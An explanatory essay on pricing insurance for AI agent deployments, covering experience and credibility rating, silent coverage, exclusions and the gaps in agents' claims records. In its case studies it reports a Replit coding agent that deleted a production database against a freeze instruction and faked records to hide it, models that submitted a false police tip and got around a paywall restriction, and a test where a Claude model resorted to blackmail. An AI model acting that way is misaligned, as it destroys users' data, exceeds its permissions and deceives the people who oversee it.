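# Experience rating and loss history in insuring AI agent deployments

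## How insurers set a price, and what they sell for AI agents

Experience rating means setting an insurance premium partly from the policyholder's own past claims. A haulage firm whose lorries crash often pays more at renewal than a firm of the same size with a clean record. Since 2025 insurers have begun to sell policies written for losses that AI agents cause, which raises the question of how much an agent's record should affect the premium. Experience rating is harder for AI agents than for haulage firms because claims are few, an agent's behaviour can change whenever the developer of its underlying model releases a new version, and one faulty model can cause losses at many customers at once.

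An AI agent is a system that takes actions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for systems built on large language models that receive a general instruction in ordinary language, then plan and carry out the task with little or no human oversight, for instance by placing orders, moving funds or changing software. The paper describes the market for insuring agents in detail, but its lead author has a commercial interest in that market and works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells such insurance, though the co-authors include people from insurers, brokers, universities and AI laboratories.

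The engineer Quanyan Zhu makes the same distinction in *Insurance of Agentic AI* (2026). A chatbot that gives bad advice creates what Zhu calls information risk, because a person still has to act on the advice before anyone loses money. A system that can authorise a payment or alter a record creates action risk, because it can cause the insured loss directly. Zhu places systems on a scale that runs from drafting assistants, through copilots that need a person's approval, to agents that transact alone and machines that act in the physical world. The same model can be used at either end of the scale, so an insurer learns much more from what a customer lets the model do than from which model it is.

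Companies that build agents, organisations that use them (deployers) and providers of the underlying models all have reasons to buy cover, both for their own losses and for their liability to others. When a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite an instruction to freeze all changes, that was the data owner's own loss. Air Canada faced liability when its chatbot invented a refund policy that the airline then had to honour. The actuary James Li notes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that no jurisdiction treats an agent as a legal person, so the law attributes its acts to its owner. Liability can also reach the seller. In 2024 a California court let a discrimination case proceed on the theory that both an employer and Workday, the vendor of its screening software, could be directly liable.

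### From expected claims to a premium

A premium has to cover the insurer's expected losses and expenses and leave its target profit. *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016) calls this relationship the fundamental insurance equation. The calculation starts from exposure, the measured amount of insured activity. Frequency is the number of claims per unit of exposure, and severity is the average cost of a claim. Multiplying the two gives the pure premium, which *Basic Ratemaking* defines as the average loss per exposure.

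A hypothetical deployer runs 40 customer-service agents for a year, an exposure of 40 agent-years. Each agent causes an average of 0.05 claims a year, for a total of two. 95% of claims cost $10,000 each, and the other 5% cost $210,000 each. The policyholder pays the first $5,000 of each claim (the deductible), and the insurer pays at most $100,000 per claim (the limit).

| Step | Calculation | Result |
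|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.95 × $10,000 + 0.05 × $210,000 | $20,000 per claim |
| Pure premium | 0.05 × $20,000 | $1,000 per agent-year |
| Expected claims, whole policy | 40 × $1,000 | $40,000 |
| After the deductible | 2 × $15,000 | $30,000 |
| After the limit | 2 × $9,750 | $19,500 |
| Premium | $19,500 ÷ 0.65 | $30,000 |

The last step adds the loading, the amount that pays for expenses, capital, uncertainty and profit. Here it is 35% of the premium, so the insurer expects a loss ratio (claims cost divided by premiums earned) of 65%. The large claim accounts for slightly more than half of the $40,000, although this deployer should expect one only every ten years. Because of the limit, the insurer pays only $100,000 of a $210,000 claim, and the deployer bears the other $110,000.

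Each of these inputs is harder to estimate for agents than the arithmetic suggests. Insurers usually estimate exposure, for example, from a company's size or revenue. Trout and colleagues object that this treats a firm with one document summariser like a firm of the same size with fleets of autonomous service agents. They would prefer to measure use directly, for instance by the volume of calls to the model. Their proposed formula otherwise follows the table above. It multiplies severity, probability and exposure, adjusts the product for the system's features, the sector and accumulation risk (the chance that one cause produces losses on many policies at once), and divides by one minus the profit margin.

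### Class, schedule, experience and retrospective rating

The simplest way to charge for all this is a class rate, one price per unit of exposure for a whole category of similar risks. Sherwood (2001), in *Individual Risk Rating*, a textbook chapter for actuaries, points out that if every member of a class were alike, differences between their claims records would be due to luck and the class rate would be the right price for each. Classes are seldom that uniform, and charging one price to members with different risks encourages adverse selection, the tendency of higher-risk customers to buy cover when the insurer cannot tell them from lower-risk ones. Careful customers find the price too high and leave, so the insurer is left with the riskier ones.

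Schedule rating adjusts the class rate for observable features that should affect losses. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy forms and rating plans for US insurers, had a general liability plan in 1997 that let an underwriter move the price by up to 10% for the condition of the premises, up to 6% for the selection and training of staff and up to 2% for a safety programme. The combined adjustment could reach 25% in either direction. Sherwood also describes a plan for roller-skating rinks. A rink got a 10% discount for floor supervision if it had one supervisor for every 200 skaters, put the supervisors in a distinctive uniform, trained them from a written programme and met several further conditions. A rink that missed any condition lost the whole discount, but one that had only just begun to comply still received it.

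Schedules therefore suit a risk that has recently changed. Sherwood's example is an apartment complex that has a new swimming pool, so its old claims contain no information about the pool. An agent that has just moved to a new model version is in much the same position.

Under experience rating, past claims change the next premium. The insurer takes the policyholder's claims from a loss run, its record of the claims made on a policy, compares them with what the class rate predicted, and gives the comparison a credibility weight, Z, between 0 and 1. In its simplest form:

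new premium = class premium × (Z × actual claims ÷ expected claims + 1 − Z)

Suppose the insurer in the example gives three years of claims a weight of 0.2. It expected to pay $58,500 over that time. If it paid $120,000, for one large claim and four small ones, the premium rises from $30,000 to about $36,300. With no claims, the premium falls to $24,000. A more typical record of six small claims and no large one lowers it to about $27,100. A deployer of this kind has roughly a three in four chance of going three years without a large claim, so most would get a discount even though their agents had not improved.

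Many experience rating plans cap how much of any single claim counts in the calculation and apply a matching cap to expected claims. Sherwood gives two to five years as the usual length of the loss record. A shorter record responds sooner to a real change in the risk but also varies more by chance.

Under retrospective rating, the policyholder pays a provisional premium for the year, and the insurer later charges more or refunds some of it based on that same year's claims. This rewards precautions faster than experience rating does, but it makes the policyholder's costs less stable, and the final bill may take many years to settle. Werner and Modlin group it with the methods insurers use for particular large commercial customers.

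Both methods also reduce moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care when someone else pays for losses. A deployer that will pay for part of a claim through a later premium, or through an adjustment to this year's, still has some reason to prevent it. Deductibles have the same effect.

### Silent coverage and the exclusions of January 2026

Much of the insurance that would cover an agent's mistake today is silent coverage, which is cover for AI losses under an older policy that neither names nor excludes them. Cyber, professional liability and directors' liability policies all contain some. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agent risk was silent as of March 2026. They also report that many portfolio managers have no data on their AI exposure and do not ask for any, so the figure can only be a rough estimate.

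Whether silent coverage pays depends on how a court or claims handler describes the loss. A cyber policy usually responds to a security event such as an intrusion. A Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026) gives the case of a company that lets an agent into its network to repair vulnerabilities. The agent exploits one of them, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. The loss looks like a breach, but there was no hacker, and the agent's access may have been authorised at first.

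Some insurers have responded with exclusions, policy terms that remove a kind of loss from cover. In January 2026, ISO introduced standard generative-AI exclusions for commercial general liability policies, which any US insurer using its forms may adopt. According to the law firm Fenwick, the new endorsement removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising out of generative AI. It defines generative AI by the ability to create content or responses, so it applies to both a chatbot that drafts text and an agent that moves money. Several insurers have filed their own exclusions. W. R. Berkley's are the broadest, with an "absolute" AI exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies. Trout and colleagues count more than 80% of such forms as approved by US regulators.

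The ISO forms matter less for agents than the attention to them suggests. General liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, and an agent that sends a payment to the wrong account causes neither. Such losses fall under professional liability and cyber policies. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, warned insurance brokers in November that exclusions were spreading through professional liability policies too. But the executives and analysts in the Carrier Management report said most cyber insurers were clarifying their existing wording and leaving the cover in place. QBE's head of cyber described AI as "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". Some in the industry were discussing narrower exclusions, such as one for failures of a single model that hit many organisations at once.

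### Policies written for AI

Affirmative coverage expressly includes defined AI losses. Insurers sell it as a separate policy or as an addition to an existing one, often with its own lower limit. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic catalogue, coding 26 products, older policy types and exclusions against 55 AI threats. Of the market's visible positions on those threats, 53% were affirmative, 27% silent and 20% exclusions. The researchers treat the 53% as an upper bound because they coded sellers' public statements and had no general access to policy wordings. For example, they recorded hallucination (a model's false output) as covered if a product page named it.

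Insurers have kept launching policies since that catalogue appeared in June. Cowbell, which insures small and mid-sized firms, had already added AI cover to a cyber policy (Cowbell, 2026). In November it launched a policy for AI agents alone, aimed at losses that standard cyber and general liability policies leave out (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). The newest entrant is Redberry, a London firm. Business Quarter's *Redberry launches liability insurance for AI agents* (2026) describes the firm's policy as a complement to conventional commercial insurance.

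| Policy | Launched | Form and published limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | 2018 | Backs a performance guarantee that an AI seller gives its customers | Leung and colleagues |
| Armilla, with Chaucer and Axis Capital | April 2025 | AI liability, up to $25 million since January 2026 | Leung and colleagues |
| AIUC | July 2025 | Agent liability tied to an audit, up to $50 million | Leung and colleagues |
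| Testudo, with Lloyd's backing | January 2026 | AI liability | Leung and colleagues |
| HSB, part of Munich Re | March 2026 | AI liability for small businesses | Leung and colleagues |
| Cowbell Prime One | April 2026 | Cyber policy with AI cover, up to $10 million | Cowbell |
| Cowbell agent liability | November 2026 | Separate policy for small and mid-sized firms | Rosanes |
| Redberry SAILL | December 2026 | Agent liability, priced deployment by deployment | Business Quarter |

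Armilla, AIUC and Testudo are managing general agents, firms that design and sell policies while insurers put up most or all of the capital. Established firms are adding AI cover to products they already sell. McGee (2026) reported in *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* that CFC added it to its intellectual property policy in September, after Beazley took a similar step. A few start-ups want to combine insurance with control of the agents. One of them, Harbor, raised $10 million in October to monitor a company's agents, block bad decisions before they take effect and bear the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

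Prices are hard to find. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, citing the news site The Information, reports that separate AI liability policies carry limits of $2 million to $50 million and cost from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year. Outsiders cannot convert that range into a rate per unit of exposure without knowing what each buyer runs. Trout and colleagues judge that the largest limits are a tenth or a hundredth of what the biggest deployments will need, and call the products expensive and often narrow in coverage.

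### What underwriters ask, and whether past claims count

An underwriter considering an agent wants to know how much it can do on its own. Trout and colleagues ask whether the system interacts with customers, whether it recommends actions or executes them, how much a person oversees it, and whether it works alone or with other agents. Their questions about the deployer's controls cover what the agent can access, whether the deployer can roll back a bad update, how often human reviewers override the agent, and who in the organisation is responsible for AI risk. Zhu would also ask which approvals an action needs before it takes effect.

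The list includes logs of incidents after deployment and procedures for reporting near misses, so a deployer with a history of incidents may well pay more or get no offer. That is an underwriter's judgement about one applicant, whereas experience rating needs a rule that turns past claims into a change of premium. A limited search in December 2026 found no insurer that had publicly described such a rule for AI agents. One may still exist, because insurers rarely publish their pricing models, and some of this cover, such as Cowbell Prime One, is "non-admitted" business, for which US insurers generally do not have to file their rates with state regulators.

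The pricing that sellers describe is closer to schedule rating. Redberry sets its premium by the assessed risk of each deployment. At its launch, AIUC promised, in the words of Fortune (2025), "pricing that reflects how safe the system is", with independent audits to establish how safe that is. Mount, another start-up, scans a customer's agents and attacks them to find weaknesses, according to its profile at the investor Y Combinator. The formula that Trout and colleagues propose has no term for the buyer's own past claims.

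The newness of these policies alone would explain much of this. Armilla's liability policy dates from April 2025 and AIUC's from July 2025, so neither company has yet covered a customer under its policy for two years. Experience rating plans normally use at least two years of loss history.

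## What the claims record of AI agents shows and leaves out

The claims record of AI agents will remain incomplete even after more years of cover, because a loss run contains only what somebody reported to an insurer under a particular policy, and many of an agent's mistakes are never reported.

A failure occurs when an agent does something it should not have done. If nobody loses anything, whether because a colleague caught the mistake or through luck, the failure is a near miss. If somebody loses money, data or business, it is a harmful incident. A paid claim is a harmful incident for which an insurer has paid. A typical entry in a loss run gives the date of the loss, the date the insurer heard of it, the amount paid so far and the reserve, which is the insurer's estimate of what it still has to pay.

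### Where incidents drop out

Trout and colleagues point out that an agent that goes wrong often keeps running and produces plausible but false answers instead of crashing, so a company without good monitoring may learn of the problem months later or never. Even an obvious failure can be hard to explain afterwards. When OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory in early 2026, the damage was plain, but Li notes that reconstructing what the agent had done and why was not straightforward. An insurer may need that explanation to decide which policy should pay.

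For a loss to enter the claims record, somebody also has to ask for money. A customer who loses $40 to a chatbot's mistake will probably accept a refund or give up. If the loss is below the deductible, the company pays it without involving its insurer. An exclusion may rule out the claim, or the company may have no suitable policy. Very large losses can bypass insurers too. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives the example of Anthropic, which agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own balance sheet. That dispute concerned copyright, not agents, but an agent's developer could pay for a disaster in the same way, and insurers' claims data would then omit the largest loss.

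A private settlement hides a case from the public and from rival insurers. If an insurer paid, its loss run still shows the amount, but the heading may not mention AI. In one of Li's hypothetical cases, an agent leaks its login credentials while calling an outside service, which leads to a cyber claim. In another, an agent working for a claims adjuster sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong person, which leads to a professional liability claim. Unless someone records that an agent was involved, nobody can identify these claims later. Since most of insurers' exposure to agents is still silent, most of the claims they have paid for agents' mistakes are probably recorded under headings like these.

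The table applies these losses of information to the earlier example of a deployer that runs 40 agents and expects two claims a year. The percentages are invented.

| Stage | Share that gets this far | Events left |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in a year | | 1,000 |
| The failure causes a loss | 10% | 100 |
| Somebody notices | 40% | 40 |
| Somebody asks for payment | 50% | 20 |
| The loss exceeds the $5,000 deductible | 20% | 4 |
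| The insurer pays under the AI policy | 50% | 2 |

Suppose a second deployer runs identical agents but keeps better logs and notices 80% of its losses. It files four claims a year, so an insurer that looked only at claims would charge it more than the first deployer, even though its agents are no worse. An insurer can correct for a difference in deductibles because it knows what each policy says. It has no similar way to correct for losses that a policyholder never noticed, or for those it left unreported to protect its premium.

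### Four cases and what a loss run would contain

The best-known case involves Air Canada's chatbot, which invented a refund policy for bereavement fares when answering a passenger in November 2022. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$812. That is far below any deductible a large airline is likely to have, so the airline's loss run would probably show no entry, or an entry with nothing paid. It also would not show how many other passengers got the same answer and never complained.

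The Replit case of July 2025 was potentially much more serious. The coding agent deleted the production database and faked about 4,000 records to cover it up, according to Trout and colleagues. The database belonged to a project of the software investor Jason Lemkin, who restored the data even though the agent had said this was impossible. Lemkin could in principle have claimed the cost of restoration under a cyber policy, and Replit could have warned its own insurer that a customer might sue. No claim by either is publicly known. Both of their loss runs are probably blank because a rollback worked, but without the rollback the same failure could have led to a large claim.

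Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google because AI summaries in its search results falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract after reading Google's results, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. Wolf River put its lost sales for 2024 at $25 million and asked for more than $110 million. Futurism's *Pants on Fire* puts the amount sought at $110 million to $210 million, and explains that the company is probably too little known to count as a public figure, so it would have to prove only that Google was negligent. Google moved the case to federal court in mid-2025, according to Mealey's *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview* (2025).

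If Google had insurance for such a claim, its loss run would then have shown an open claim with some legal costs, no compensation paid and a reserve that could reasonably have been anything from a small sum to tens of millions of dollars. An experience-rated premium would depend mainly on one claims handler's guess about a new kind of lawsuit. More such claims are accumulating. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google was ordered in July 2026 to defend a similar suit by the activist Robby Starbuck.

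The Philadelphia case would not appear in a loss run. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was a police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form, saying it might have information about a case. Police did not know until Anthropic told them 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators.

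*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes this and similar cases, including models that submitted sensitive forms on real websites and models that got around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact". Nobody is known to have claimed compensation for the false tip, so it counts as a near miss for insurance purposes, although it did waste some police time. It is useful evidence for any insurer whose customers run agents on the same model, but even complete loss runs for those customers would omit it because it happened during the developer's own testing.

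Google's summaries and Air Canada's chatbot only produced text. The systems in the Replit and Philadelphia cases took actions, which is the risk that agent policies are meant to cover, but those two cases would have left the least information in insurers' records.

### Lawsuits, incident databases and surveys

Zhu writes that public loss data on agents is limited and that developers' test results, though useful, are not loss experience. Zhu's timeline of six public events relevant to agent insurance illustrates the problem. Only one of them, the Air Canada ruling, involved a tribunal ordering compensation for an AI system's mistake. The others include a demonstration of an AI worm, a test in which a Claude model resorted to blackmail, and OpenAI's introduction of confirmation steps for its agent's actions.

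Lawsuits are easier to count than failures, but the totals vary widely by source. Trout and colleagues report about 800 AI suits by US consumers in 2025, 140% more than in 2024. According to CSIS, Testudo, which sells AI liability cover, found that US suits over generative AI grew 137% in the same year. When Trout and colleagues searched a George Washington University database of AI litigation, they found only 173 cases about generative AI or agents filed from 2023 to 2025. All these figures suggest growth, but none can serve as a claims frequency. A suit is an allegation, and many of these are copyright disputes over training data, which are of little use for estimating how often an agent makes a costly mistake.

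Public databases such as the AI Incident Database, which relies on media reports and volunteers, include some cases that never reach a court. Their coverage depends on what journalists find interesting. Reports increase as AI gets more attention, but decrease as familiar kinds of failure stop being news. Trout and colleagues suspect the second effect is much larger, which would mean the databases miss a growing share of incidents. The entries also rarely have enough detail for pricing, and some concern harms to society for which nobody could sue.

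Insurers' surveys collect opinions about risk, not loss data. Nearly half of the respondents to a Lloyd's Market Association survey, almost all of them underwriters, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey by the consultancy Deloitte, only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Trout and colleagues consider this gap a warning sign. It may arise partly because underwriters choose better-run customers, and the two surveys also asked different people about different things.

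### AIUC's index of incidents and usage

Road safety researchers divide deaths by miles driven to account for changes in traffic. Staff at AIUC tried to calculate a similar rate for AI from public data, and Trout and colleagues present the result. They found that incidents grew by about 100% a year between 2023 and 2025 while usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of usage fell by roughly 80% in two years. AIUC has a commercial interest in showing that the risk is manageable, but it published unusually detailed reasons to distrust the figure.

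The incident index is an average of four series:

- generative AI cases in the AI Incident Database
- lawsuits from the George Washington University database
- OpenAI's figures on illegal-content notices, its own moderation and its reports to the US clearing house for missing and exploited children
- Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and its reports to the same clearing house

The usage index combines users of Google's Gemini, users of ChatGPT, daily ChatGPT messages, the volume of text that models process, and businesses' spending on access to models. Business spending has double weight because the other four mostly reflect consumers. AIUC set each series to 1 in its first year, where data existed, and averaged them. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, a ratio of incidents to usage of about 0.2.

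AIUC then left out one or two of the series at a time to test whether the result depended on them. The ratio fell in 44 of 45 combinations, and with one series missing it ended between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level. The exception left out both the lawsuits and the incident database, so only the companies' own figures remained. These have so little data for 2023 that the incident index rose to 146 times its starting value. AIUC reasonably treats that as an artefact, but it also means that the decline since 2023 depends largely on news coverage and lawsuits, the two series with enough data for 2023.

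The tests cannot reveal whether the series measure the right thing. AIUC's comparisons of individual pairs are more informative here.

| Comparison | Growth in incidents | Growth in usage | Incidents per use at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole index, 2023–2025 | 3.8 times | 19.3 times | 20% |
| Reported incidents and business spending, 2023–2025 | about 2 times | 25 times | 9% |
| Lawsuits and business spending, 2023–2025 | about 3 times | 25 times | 12% |
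| OpenAI's moderation figures and ChatGPT messages, 2024–2025 | 5.1 times | 5.8 times | 88% |

Only the last row takes both figures from the same company, and it shows by far the smallest decline. An 80% fall over two years is equivalent to about 55% a year, while OpenAI's figures fell by about 12% in the one year available. AIUC attributes this to OpenAI getting better at finding violations, which pushed its count up even if the true rate of harm was falling faster. That may be correct, but poor detection could likewise have kept the number of reported incidents down in the other rows.

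Trout and colleagues concede that three annual data points cannot establish a statistical trend. They also call the incident index noisy, because it mixes actual harm with misuse that companies blocked and accusations that courts have not tested. Companies have reason to keep failures quiet, so the true rate inside businesses is unknown. Account bans usually reflect what users tried to do, not agent errors such as deleting the wrong file. None of the series includes insurance claims or the size of losses.

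Even if the decline is real, it does not mean insurers should expect fewer claims. By AIUC's own figures, total incidents almost quadrupled because usage grew much faster than safety improved. An insurer that charges by usage could lower its rate, but one that charges by company revenue, as many do, might need to raise it because the same revenue now comes with far more AI activity.

### Why a clean record may be unfinished

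Some claims missing from a loss run will arrive later. The passenger in the Air Canada case waited about 15 months for a ruling on a dispute of a few hundred dollars. Claims can also grow after they are filed. One job applicant started the discrimination case against Workday, and in May 2025 a court let it proceed as a nationwide collective action, as Li recounts.

Suppose that 40% of a deployer's claims reach the insurer by the end of the year in which the harm occurs, 70% by the end of the next year and 90% by the end of the year after that. The deployer with 40 agents causes an average of six claims in three years. By the end of the third year, the insurer would have heard of four on average, so a third would be missing from the record. Growth increases the missing share because more of the claims come from recent activity and have had less time to be reported. If the deployer had 10 agents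 in the first year, 20 in the second and 40 in the third, it would cause an average of 3.5 claims and the insurer would have heard of about two, leaving over 40% missing. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on the most advanced AI models grew by more than 300% in 2025, which suggests that many deployers are in this position.

Actuaries call the missing claims "incurred but not reported". In established lines of insurance, they estimate these claims from how quickly claims from earlier years were reported, but agent policies have hardly any earlier years. Deciding how much weight to give such a short record, even a complete one, is a separate statistical question.

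Asbestos is the extreme case of delayed claims. Mesothelioma, a cancer it causes, usually appears decades after a worker breathes in the fibres. Insurers that covered asbestos manufacturers in the 1950s collected premiums for years and saw few claims. An underwriter who checked a manufacturer's last five years of claims in 1955 could have concluded that it was an excellent risk. In 1973 a US appeals court upheld a verdict against manufacturers that had failed to warn insulation workers, and suits multiplied. Johns-Manville, the largest US producer, sought bankruptcy protection in 1982. The old policies covered injuries that happened while they were in force, no matter when the worker sued, so insurers had to pay on contracts they had sold decades before. The losses helped bring Lloyd's of London close to collapse in the early 1990s.

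Agents are unlikely to produce delays that long in most uses. Trout and colleagues expect hidden flaws to have less time to build up than in cases of toxic exposure, because developers rebuild much of the technology every few months. This is a good argument about flaws in the software, but it applies less well to work the software has already done. Replacing an agent does not correct the mistakes it made when it filed tax returns, rejected job applicants or drafted contracts, and some of those mistakes may take years to surface.

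Many professional liability and cyber policies are "claims-made", meaning they cover claims made during the policy period rather than harm done during it. This protects insurers from a long run of late claims like those over asbestos, since they can raise the price or stop offering cover once claims begin to arrive. As a result, this year's claims may come from an agent the deployer retired two years ago, and the current agent's mistakes will show up in later years.

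### Pooling what insurers know

No single insurer has enough agent claims to learn much from, so several proposals would combine insurers' records. Trout and colleagues want a shared database of both claims and near misses. Each entry would include the underlying model and version, the type of harm, the estimated loss and, where possible, the cause and the agent's logs. Recording the model version would help insurers see whether failures at unrelated companies had the same origin, which they can't tell from one company's loss run.

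Their closest model is CyberAcuView, which major cyber insurers founded in 2021, about two decades after cyber insurance began, to combine their data and share the analysis. An older example from medicine is the Closed Claims Project, which collected confidential malpractice claims against US anaesthetists and used them to work out safer practices. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, death and permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32% of claims. Trout and colleagues give the project much of the credit for safer anaesthesia, although monitoring equipment improved over the same period. The comparison with AI is also limited because AI models change much more from year to year than the human body under anaesthetic does.

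The McCarran-Ferguson Act, a federal statute, mostly shields US insurers from competition law when they pool claims data, but they hold back because the data are worth money. In a new line of insurance, a company that knows which customers are risky can undercut its rivals on the safer ones and leave them the rest. Trout and colleagues reply that agent data go out of date within months, so the advantage will not last. But pooled data would go out of date just as quickly, so sharing them is less valuable too. A young firm such as AIUC also has more to gain from a common pool than an insurer that already has many claims on record.

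They also argue that AI data are less sensitive than cyber data, since the rate at which a model invents facts doesn't help hackers or identify anyone. This is true of error rates, but the logs and transcripts they would like in the database may contain customers' messages and descriptions of a company's systems. Removing those details protects the people involved but can also remove the explanation of what went wrong. Reviewers of their paper also said that a form detailed enough to be useful across every industry could be too burdensome for deployers to fill in.

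Governments could collect some of the information themselves. CSIS recommends an incident database at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, modelled on the system through which pilots and others confidentially report aviation safety problems. It considers this the cheapest of its four proposals and the one on which the rest depend. Trout and colleagues also support a voluntary database, but doubt that developers will report near misses that could damage their reputations. Anthropic's report on the Philadelphia tip is a partial counterexample. The company disclosed the case itself, but it left most of the other organisations unnamed, partly at their request, and gave less detail than it otherwise would have. Insurers may not always want openness either. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that some cyber insurers helped policyholders bury damaging information to protect those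 clients from lawsuits.

For these reasons, Trout and colleagues conclude that some disclosure will have to be compulsory. US states began requiring companies to report data breaches in the early 2000s, starting with California, and those laws gave cyber insurers information they could not have obtained from their own customers. The EU's AI Act already requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but much of that information will go only to regulators. The mandate that Trout and colleagues recommend would cover only severe incidents, so near misses would still depend on voluntary reports.

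## How much weight a deployment's own claims history deserves

Even a complete claims record partly reflects luck. A careful deployer can have two claims in a year while a careless one has none, so an insurer has to decide how far a year's claims should move the price. Actuaries use credibility theory to make this decision, giving the deployment's own record a credibility weight, Z.

### How many claims make a record reliable

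The American actuary Albert Mowbray gave an early answer in 1914. Workers' compensation insurance was then new in the United States, and insurers wanted to know how much payroll they had to observe before they could depend on the resulting rate. Mowbray's approach starts from a target, for example that the observed number of claims should be within 5% of its long-run average 90% of the time. If claims occur independently and a policyholder expects n of them, the actual number will be within 1.645 × √n of that expectation in about 90% of cases. The target is met when 1.645 × √n is no more than 5% of n:

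n = (1.645 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 1,082 claims

A policyholder that expects at least 1,082 claims has "full credibility", and the insurer can price it on its own record alone. If it expects fewer, its record gets a weight of √(n ÷ 1,082), where n is the number of claims it expects. The deployer with 40 agents expects two claims a year, so it would need 541 years to reach full credibility. After three years, its record would get a weight of about 7%. If the insurer wants a reliable figure for the cost of claims, the standard is higher, because claims vary in size as well as number. With the claim sizes in that deployer's example, the standard would be about 6,200 claims.

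The 5% and the 90% are conventions that an insurer could set differently. A deeper objection is that the method considers only one of the two numbers the insurer is combining. Morris (2026), in *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay*, points out that it determines when a policyholder is large enough to be rated on its own record but does not compare policyholders with their portfolio. In a class of identical risks, an insurer should ignore even a record of 1,082 claims, because any difference from the class average is due to chance.

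### Combining the record with the class rate

In 1970 the actuaries Hans Bühlmann and Erwin Straub published the formula that has been the textbook standard since:

price = (1 − Z) × class rate + Z × own record, where Z = E ÷ (E + K)

E is the exposure the insurer has observed, here in agent-years. K is the amount of exposure at which the policyholder's own record and the class rate deserve equal weight. An actuary calculates K by dividing the chance variation within one policyholder's results by the variation in true risk between policyholders. K rises as results become more erratic or policyholders' true risks become more alike, because more of the difference between their records is then luck.

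Suppose a class of customer-service agents averages 0.05 claims per agent-year and K is 20 agent-years. A deployer that has run one agent for three years has an E of 3, so Z is 3 ÷ 23, or 13%. If those years were free of claims, the deployer gets a 13% discount. If there was one claim, its own record is 0.333 claims per agent-year, nearly seven times the class average, and the new rate is:

(20 ÷ 23) × 0.05 + (3 ÷ 23) × 0.333 = 0.087 claims per agent-year

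That is a surcharge of 74%, even though the record has a weight of only 13%. About one in seven agents of exactly average quality will have at least one claim in three years, so some deployers would pay the surcharge through bad luck alone.

The result depends heavily on K. A value of 20 implies a very mixed class, in which the standard deviation of deployers' true claim rates equals the average rate. If the standard deviation were half the average rate, K would be 80.

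| Claims in three agent-years | Change in price if K is 20 | Change in price if K is 80 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −13% | −4% |
| One | +74% | +20% |
| Two | +161% | +45% |

Insurers normally estimate K from several years of results for many policyholders. Companies that sell agent policies have no such data yet, so any K they use today is a judgement about how much deployers differ.

The deployer with 40 agents would collect 120 agent-years in three years, which gives a Z of 86% if K is 20. The insurer in the premium example gave the same three years a weight of only 20%, partly because it was weighing the cost of claims. One large claim can dominate a record of costs, and with the claim sizes in the example K rises from 20 to 115, which lowers Z to 51%. The rest of the difference would have to come from a more uniform class or from the fact that 40 copies of one model do not provide 40 independent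 sets of evidence.

The formula also gives an insurer only an average. In *Effective Experience Rating for Large Insurance Portfolios via Surrogate Modeling*, Calcetero Vanegas, Badescu and Lin (2024) object that the formula does not show how uncertain the estimate is or how bad a year could be, and that it is exact only under restrictive assumptions. They prefer a full Bayesian calculation, which starts with a range of possible claim rates and revises the whole range as claims arrive. Because this is slow for a large portfolio, they propose running it on a small share of policies, such as 5%, and fitting a simpler formula that approximates the results for the rest.

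An insurer with only a few hundred agent policies could run the full calculation on all of them. Suppose true claim rates in the example follow an exponential distribution, which is consistent with a K of 20 and puts many deployers below the average and a few far above it. After three clean years, the full calculation gives the same 13% discount, along with a one in twenty chance that the deployer's true rate is above 0.13, or 2.6 times the class average. The insurer can use that probability when deciding how much loading to add for uncertainty.

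### What a clean record can rule out

A deployer may offer years without a serious failure as evidence that its agents are safe. If such failures are independent and happen at an average rate of p per agent-year, the chance of seeing none in n agent-years is e^(−pn). This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n agent-years without a serious failure, an insurer that relies on this record alone can therefore be 95% confident only that the true rate is below 3/n.

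For three clean agent-years, the limit is one failure per agent-year, which is 20 times the class average in the example. Being 95% confident that failures occur less than once per 10,000 agent-years requires about 30,000 clean agent-years, which the deployer with 40 agents would need 750 years to collect. If one failure happened in that time, the requirement would rise to about 47,000 agent-years. Running 30,000 copies of one model for a year would not meet the requirement either, because the copies are not independent and may all contain a fault that nothing has triggered yet.

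Failures this rare can still account for most of the price. A failure that costs $50 million and happens once in 10,000 agent-years adds $5,000 a year to each agent's expected cost, five times the $1,000 pure premium for all the ordinary claims in the example. An insurer whose limit is high enough to cover such a loss cannot tell from any single customer's record whether to charge for it.

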